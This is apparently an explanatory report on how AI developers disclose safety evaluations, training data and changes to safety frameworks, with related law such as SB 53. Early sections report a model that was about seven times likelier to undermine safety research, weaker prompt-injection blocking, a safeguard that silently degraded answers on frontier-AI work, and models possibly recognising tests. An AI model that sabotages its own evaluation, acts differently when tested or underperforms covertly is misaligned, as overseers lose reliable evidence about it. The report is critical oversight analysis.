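The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

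They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination and comparisons with competitors' models, although it had stopped publishing some details about contaminated training data. When a benchmark tests for dangerous abilities, a low score that outsiders can't reproduce is a bigger problem than a high one, because a high score would not reassure anyone that the model is safe.

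More seriously, CAISS criticises the card's conclusions, saying that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI safety institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling self-harm and at blocking prompt injections, which are hidden instructions planted in material the model reads. CAISS says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable declines.

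The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% call for different responses. Anthropic disclosed the finding, but it still had to explain why the conclusion held. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own.

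Anthropic now sets out this reasoning in more detail. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the limitations section that follows, Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This format makes the reasoning easier to examine, because a critic can dispute one claim and see which others depend on it.

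CAISS also objected to a safeguard that weakened the model on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card, where Anthropic wrote that it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the safeguard, but people using the model would not have known when it was active. Outside testers might also have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer about AI research for the model's full capability.

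Anthropic soon changed the safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models notes, in a changelog entry dated two days after publication, that the original text described only the safeguard's initial version. Anthropic also removed a word to clarify that these safeguards were "no longer different in nature" from the others. CAISS's objection applies to the original design, so readers of the current card need the changelog to understand it.

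### One claim from a current card

In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with developing novel biological or chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks.

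| Step | What Anthropic reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths | How well performance on these tasks predicts success with a weapon |
| Result | No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days | How long teams without the model would really have taken |
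| Threshold | CB-2 | Which scores would have crossed it |
| Reason | The model is good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which details matter | Whether an expert could supply the missing judgement |
| Detail | Teams had significant problems with the products and tools they used | Whether better tools would have produced better submissions |

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion. So does the model's poor judgement of novelty, because CB-2 concerns novel weapons. But a team of phage experts produced the highest-rated submission, which suggests that people who can correct the model's mistakes get more from it. These people are also the most likely to attempt a novel weapon. The trouble with the tools may also have made the model look less capable than it is.

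The threshold is the weakest step in the argument. Graders estimated 8.4 working days for the earlier Opus 5.5, so the estimate has risen by almost 80%. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but he asks what higher estimate would have changed the decision and doubts that this method will reveal a dangerous jump in advance. Anthropic might be worried by an estimate of 30 or 60 days, or it might treat it as another modest improvement.

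This vagueness leads to disagreements. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision on a different threshold, the one for automating AI research, and cites METR's estimate that AI has already sped up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If Anthropic had published in advance what evidence would meet the threshold, the dispute would be about the measurement rather than what the threshold means.

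Most people can use only Fable 5.2. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer this model to everyone. The five steps apply here too, but this claim needs different evidence. Readers would need to know who tried to get past the safeguards, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and what success rate would have stopped the release. Evidence that the model falls short of CB-2 can't replace this information, because a model below that threshold may still help people make known weapons.

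### Wording repeated from card to card

Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the 5.2 card and those in earlier cards. Anthropic also words its conclusions about the biological thresholds almost identically in its cards for Opus 5 and the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that many passages in OpenAI's latest card have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect.

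If a developer reaches the same conclusion about two models, repeating the same wording makes any later change easier for readers to notice. Anthropic has changed its wording at least once. After Fable 5, it rated alignment risk "low" rather than "very low", and in the card for the 5.1 models it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A risk label can also stay the same while the risk grows. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Previous reports had also used "very low", so a reader who compared only those two words would have missed the increase.

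### Reasons for withholding detail

Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons developers might leave out details that STREAM asks for. A sample question about biological weapons could help someone build one, and published questions can contaminate training data. Information about elicitation could help attackers or competitors.

The first two reasons justify keeping most questions private, but not withholding every example. OpenAI has published test questions with the sensitive parts removed, and releasing one question out of 33 would do little to spoil a test. Reed and colleagues propose that an independent group receive the full elicitation details and publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice. This would help, but readers would need to know who the group was, who paid it and what it saw. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluators seldom disclose this information.

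Developers have a better case for keeping safeguards secret. A precise description of what a classifier blocks would help people evade it. Reporting how many attempts testers made and how often they succeeded is much less risky, provided the developer fixes the weaknesses first. SecureBio could publish its access dates, the versions it tested and the problem it found because OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

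Developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than set thresholds, since nobody yet knows exactly which scores indicate danger. A published threshold could also tempt them to stop improving a test once the model scores just below it. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which they could revise if they explained why. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally. If it published them, it could still disregard a poorly chosen threshold but would have to explain why.

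*Benchmark Contamination* attributes some gaps to limited space. A card covers dozens of tests, so details of each method are "structurally absent rather than withheld". That may be true of short cards, but the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Willison. An appendix of a few pages could list the number of questions, the number of attempts and the experts' scores for every test, and none of those figures would help anyone build a weapon.

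Developers can at least mark what they have removed, as with withheld data and code. Anthropic said in its April report on Mythos Preview that it had redacted some text, and its August report has a section on the scope of its redactions. When removals are marked, an outsider can ask an auditor with access whether the missing passages support the conclusion.

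## What do the leading developers leave out, and do they say when commitments change?

Marked redactions show readers that something is missing, but most omissions are unmarked. A company can leave its training data out of a system card, or drop a promise from its safety framework, without saying so. An auditor can find such gaps only by comparing the document with an earlier version or with a list of what the company could have disclosed.

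### Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. A company earns the point for data size, for example, by stating how much data it used to build the model.

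Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Some points don't require the information itself. For example, a company that rents its computers can earn the energy-use point by saying it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. A high score is evidence that a company was open, but the team did not test whether its disclosures were true.

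The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. The fall can be split into three parts using the published scores.

| Companies | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that were scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.7 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 in 2025, including four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

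About half of the fall comes from the newcomers (DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, xAI and Midjourney with 14 each), and only about a third comes from lower scores among companies scored in both years. None of the newcomers submitted a report on its own practices, so the team compiled one for each from public documents. Reports compiled this way score about half as high as those that companies write, partly because companies disclose new information in theirs.

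Even the six-point decline may not mean that the nine companies disclosed less. The team wrote 55 new indicators, modified 36 and kept only nine unchanged. It also made some indicators stricter, so a company no longer earns a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports. The totals don't show how much of the decline is due to these changes. Some companies' scores also changed far more than the average. IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

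Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs described its training data as "A corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens", but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Mistral, by contrast, lost its point for open weights because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one. It said so plainly, so it described its release as clearly as before even though it released less.

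No 2026 edition of the Index seems to have appeared. Its own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers nothing later than December 2025, so the scores describe models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Where companies disclose least

| Area | Average share of points | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points at all, for size, languages, subjects or access |
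| Usage | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model |
| Computing power | 26% | Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact |
| Effects after release | 29% | Few companies said who uses their models and in which products |
| Sources of the training data | 31% | Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |

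Companies were much more willing to publish results on what their models can do, and 12 of the 13 did. But none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

Some companies now admit that they are withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same boilerplate answer, that the information "is proprietary and not disclosed publicly". This is still more useful than no answer. Google sometimes gave reasons specific to the subject, such as that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors reconstruct its methods.

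IBM earned every point for data and computing power, so a company can disclose all of this and stay in business. But IBM probably risked less by disclosing it than Google or Anthropic would. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and competitors have less reason to copy a small model than a leading one. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what a model was trained on before they build it into a product.

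### What two laws require about training data

Lawmakers have intervened on training data, the weakest area in the Index. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

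| | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, with narrow exceptions | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Format | None prescribed | A template with three sections: general information, data sources, and data processing |
| Sources | A high-level summary | Public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, each in its own section |
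| Amount | A range or estimate | Size for each type of content, such as text or video |
| Rights | Whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information | How the developer respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content |
| Deadline | 1 January 2026 | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |

The California law gives developers a lot of leeway. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the law does not define "high-level". The law also has no penalties of its own. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) predicts that the state's attorney general will rely on a general law against unfair competition instead.

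OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published the training data disclosures required by California's AB 2013 by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, while xAI sued to have the law struck down. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as broad and lacking detail about particular datasets. Both companies said their data may include copyrighted material, according to an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. Any company that trains on web pages could say the same, and a novelist can't tell from it whether her books are in the data. It may still be all the law requires. Nobody appears to have audited the California disclosures systematically.

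The EU template is more demanding, particularly for scraped websites. Developers must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, by size. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure size and whether developers needed one list for all content or one for each type. Video files are far larger than text, so in a single list ranked by file size, video sites could fill the top 10% and push out every newspaper.

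### How specific are the EU summaries?

In March 2026, seven months after developers had to start publishing training data summaries for new models, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), from Tech Policy Press, found no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Five days after that date, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries.

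By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none the Lab could find. Summaries made up 66% of the combined total in August and 63% in December, so the gap has not narrowed. These shares are rough. One summary can cover several models, and some summaries counted as missing may exist where nobody has looked, since the EU rules don't set a single place for publication.

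The Lab's researchers also grade the summaries, using a method they describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). An evaluator scores each of 242 small requirements, such as whether the developer's name is present, as 1, 0.5 or 0, and gives the important ones more weight. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find and understand the information, for example to enforce their copyright.

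| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, once C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness. OpenAI's six all have the same pair of grades, as do seven of Anthropic's eight. Reusing most of the text from model to model would likely produce such matches, but they don't prove that the companies do this.

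Microsoft's document for Phi-4 has the lowest grades, D and F. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question and would fit any product. However, Microsoft never labelled the document as its EU summary, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because it released Phi-4 before August 2025.

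SpeakLeash, an open Polish project, was much more specific about its Bielik model. It used an optional comment field to say that the data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. It still lost marks because it referred readers to other papers for its list of public datasets.

A low grade doesn't mean that a developer broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who filled them in. The evaluators read only the summaries, not the training data, so even a highly graded summary may be false. A developer that falsely says it used no synthetic data could score better, because the evaluators would skip the follow-up questions instead of marking it down for leaving them blank. Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, scored highly partly because the template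 requires little information from such developers.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is mostly a set of promises, and the wording of each one matters because California's SB 53 allows fines for developers that violate their own frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors, since one that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

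The weakest parts were those that would most limit a developer's freedom. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A developer that promises only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise, and outsiders can't check whether it considered one.

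The percentages depend heavily on the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from a risk management framework that three of them had helped to write. They concede that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They scored the companies' written frameworks, not their practices. At least six of the twelve companies have since revised their frameworks, so those companies' scores no longer describe the current versions.

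### How to measure a silent revision

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Five developers had only one version, so the results on changes come from the other seven. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions, including commitments with no counterpart in the earlier text.

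A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu compared each material change with the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post, and sorted the changes into three groups.

| Group | What a reader of the account learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog explains that its response to high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
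| Partially announced | That something changed in this area, but not what or in which direction | Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" after halving how often it must review its framework |
| Silent | Nothing about this commitment | OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", then made outside testing discretionary |

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

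strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 shows how the two rates are calculated. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. Of the 61 commitments, 56 kept their meaning, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. All five are visible in the redline, so none counts toward either rate, and both rates are 0% (0/5).

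Anthropic also provided two short written summaries. They announce three of the five changes, mention a fourth (how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports) without giving its direction, and omit the fifth (when an internal model must appear in such a report). If readers had only these summaries, the strict rate would be 2/5, or 40%, counting the fourth and fifth changes, and the lenient rate would be 1/5, or 20%, counting only the fifth. The redline is clearly better, but its score of zero follows from the definition. It shows the changed words but leaves readers to work out which changes matter and whether they weaken a promise.

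### What developers left unannounced

Zhu could calculate the rates for eight of the twelve revisions. The redlined revisions are not part of these totals.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
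| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no account of any of them. These revisions have no silent revision rate, so they do not affect the average. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

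In its account of version 3.0, which runs to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic openly defends giving up a promise to pause development on its own, but never mentions that it also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Developers that listed their changes had a somewhat lower strict rate than those that wrote prose (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions, the difference could easily be chance.

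The rates also depend on whether one counts individual changes or changed sections. If each changed section counts once, and counts as announced when any of its changes was announced, the strict rate drops to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu alone wrote the rules for sorting the changes and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude helped with the initial coding, and Claude models ran every check of the coding's reliability. The codes from two of these models matched Zhu's final codes only moderately on whether changes were announced (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect), mostly because the models and Zhu distinguished announced from partially announced changes differently.

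When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. We can therefore be fairly confident that developers did not clearly announce most material changes, but much less sure how many they failed to mention at all. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so other researchers can repeat the work.

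### Are the promises getting weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

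A developer can sensibly weaken a commitment, for example by dropping a threshold that no longer measures anything useful or replacing a promise it could not have kept. Readers can judge those reasons only if they know the commitment changed.

On the strict measure, which requires a clear announcement, developers failed to announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, which requires only a mention of the general subject, the figures were 33% and 30%. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

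The gap is only suggestive, because it depends on just 54 strengthenings and because changes within one revision are not independent, since the same people usually write the whole account. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid a change deliberately. People who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

The new rules on revisions don't require developers to list every change. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to its framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer could satisfy either rule by describing its changes in general terms, as Microsoft did.

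In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only those that exceed them. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document about its legal duties, lists four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. The changelog shows that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March 2026, but readers can't compare the old tiers with the new ones.

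## Why are empty statements written, and what happens when one is false?

When Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its danger levels, the definition became harder to test and therefore harder to violate. Vague statements in papers protect their authors in the same way and rarely cause them trouble. A specific statement takes work, someone may show that it is false, and it may point a reviewer or a court to a problem they would have missed.

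### What a specific statement costs

Authors who only wanted to avoid trouble would choose the statement with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = hours of work + chance of a serious objection × hours lost to it

Suppose a team's method has a known risk, and a serious objection would mean 200 hours of revising and resubmitting. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Statement | Work | Chance of a serious objection | Expected cost |
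|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: the method "may have societal impacts" | 0 hours | 1% | 2 hours |
| Specific and false: reports a test of the risk that nobody ran | 1 hour | 4% | 9 hours |
| Specific and accurate: names the risk and reports a real test | 3 hours | 5% | 13 hours |

The accurate statement takes the most time, partly because reviewers can object to its details. If the conference began checking reported tests and caught 20% of the false ones, the false statement would take 41 hours on average (1 + 0.20 × 200), but the vague statement would still take the least time. Guidance that cut the work on the accurate statement to zero would not change this, because reviewers' objections would still take up 10 hours of the team's time.

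With the checks in place, an accurate statement becomes the least burdensome option once reviewers seriously object to vague ones more than 6.5% of the time (13/200). Without the checks, a false statement would be the least burdensome option at a conference that punished vagueness this often.

The comparison leaves out the benefits of an honest statement, such as readers' trust, and nobody has measured the real chances. Reviewers may also punish detail less than assumed in the table. In 2020 and 2021, language technology submissions with more "yes" answers on reproducibility generally had higher acceptance rates.

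Prunkl and colleagues predicted several of these problems when the NeurIPS requirement was new. They expected authors near a deadline to work on the paper instead of the impact statement, especially if the statement hardly affected acceptance. They also warned that companies have reasons to play down risks, to protect their business and avoid legal liability. They thought that guidance would help but that very prescriptive guidance could lead to boilerplate.

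### How researchers explain it

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of them in AI or related fields, about the unintended consequences of research. All 20 thought researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. They did so when required, for example in a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. One professor called impact statements formalities that researchers have "to do to get publications". A doctoral student, speaking as a reviewer, said that most reviewers don't seriously consider the statement when they decide on a paper.

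These answers are consistent with wanting to avoid trouble, but many of the others have little to do with it. Some participants believed their work was too far from practical use to cause harm, or that research meant to benefit society needed less scrutiny. Some relied on ethics boards, although the federal rules for American boards exclude effects on society at large from review. Several said they had no method for anticipating consequences and wanted guidelines or examples. Yet 18 of the 20 participants could recall unintended consequences of their own work.

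The interviews don't show how common each reason is, because Do and colleagues chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, and some participants described their colleagues' attitudes rather than their own.

Evidence from nanoscience also suggests that lack of skill is part of the problem. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked grant applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who covered larger effects had involved specialists from other disciplines, and threatening the rest with rejection would not have given them that expertise.

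### Ethics flags at conferences

A conference can punish a bad statement only if someone notices it. Prunkl and colleagues count more than 11,000 submissions to NeurIPS 2020. Only 13 papers reached the ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four of those. The rules did not allow rejection over the impact statement alone, so the four rejections presumably concerned the research itself.

Conferences can also publish a paper with a warning. In 2015, SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, accepted a study of internet censorship that used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After a long debate, the programme committee added a note about the ethical controversy to the beginning of the paper.

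Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors do after a paper flagged for ethics review is rejected or withdrawn. They collected 47,893 submissions to the ICLR conference, which publishes its reviews, and found 2,498 that at least one reviewer had flagged. The yearly number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers, confirmed 446 matches by reading each pair, and compared the parts that the reviewer had criticised.

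| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Nishi and colleagues emphasise that 83% of the resubmissions show no change to the research. But changes in wording also matter for disclosure, because an author who adds an honest account of a risk has improved the statement even if the experiment stays the same. If these changes are included, authors responded in some way in 229 resubmissions (51%), though a new paragraph on harms may itself be boilerplate.

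A flag records one reviewer's concern, which may be mistaken or already dealt with, so the 83% is not a failure rate for authors. The 17% who changed their research may have done so for reasons other than the flag. The remaining 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers had no confirmed public successor, and some of their authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, although a conference has the most influence over a paper it is about to publish.

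Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors had or had not made changes. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so reviewers who raise an ethical concern do not necessarily oppose the paper. Only three of the 25 researchers they invited responded. One compared peer review to a "coin flip", and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but hardly changed the methods and results.

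### What journal editors can do

Journals can act after publication, but editors disagree about how far their powers go. *The gap between promise and reality*, a guest editorial by Jamshidi-Naeini, Brown and colleagues, describes their attempts to obtain data that authors had promised to share. They wrote it for the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. They work in epidemiology and biostatistics, so their cases are a baseline for comparison with AI papers.

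| What the authors said | What the editor or journal did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset was "huge", contained identifiable information and was needed for further work | Called the request reasonable but claimed to have no authority to enforce it | No data |
| Ethics approval and consent did not allow sharing | Asked for documents from the ethics board | The board allowed sharing of de-identified data under an agreement |
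| A European court ruling on data transfers prevented sharing | Published a correction to the data availability statement | No data, but an accurate statement |

The editor who made the most progress did so simply by asking for documents. The authors had given a plausible reason for refusing to share their data, but the board was willing to allow sharing on certain conditions. Editors can ask for evidence of an obstacle even if they have no power to punish authors. A correction also helps because it lets readers know not to expect the data, although they still cannot check the results.

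Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues believe editors can go further and retract a paper if its authors break their promise to share data. They add that such a promise may sometimes amount to falsification, a form of research misconduct. In its comment on the editorial, COPE points out that its retraction guidelines do not list data-sharing failures as a reason for retraction. The charge fits authors who never intended to share, or knew they couldn't, but not those whose circumstances changed later. The publishers that retracted papers on the autism photographs had stronger grounds, since they also doubted the data.

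Authors can also struggle to correct their own statements. Two of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed discovered unintended consequences only after publication, and said they could not update their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

### What SB 53 forbids

Companies face larger penalties than academic authors. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) regulates frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines.

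| Conduct | Who must avoid it | Exception for good faith | Maximum fine for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | All frontier developers | Yes | $1 million |
| A materially false or misleading statement about following its own safety framework | Large developers | Yes | $1 million |
| Breaking its own safety framework | Large developers | No | $1 million |
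| Failing to publish a required document | All frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No | $1 million |

The fines apply to each violation and depend on its severity. The exception covers only statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill introduced this exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

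The ban covers only some safety claims. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The ban would not cover a false statement about bias or ordinary privacy problems, though other laws might.

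SB 53 also makes a false statement more likely to be discovered. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, although the legislature removed contractors from this protection. If a developer redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, which would let investigators compare the two versions.

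### Allegations and lawsuits in 2026

In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) it was confident in its compliance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported further allegations in September from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

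OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said its approach was still based on another document, its Preparedness Framework, and it had published tests under that one. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately. If so, it may have kept its promise but failed in its separate duty to publish a summary of the results. California does not appear to have announced any fine under SB 53.

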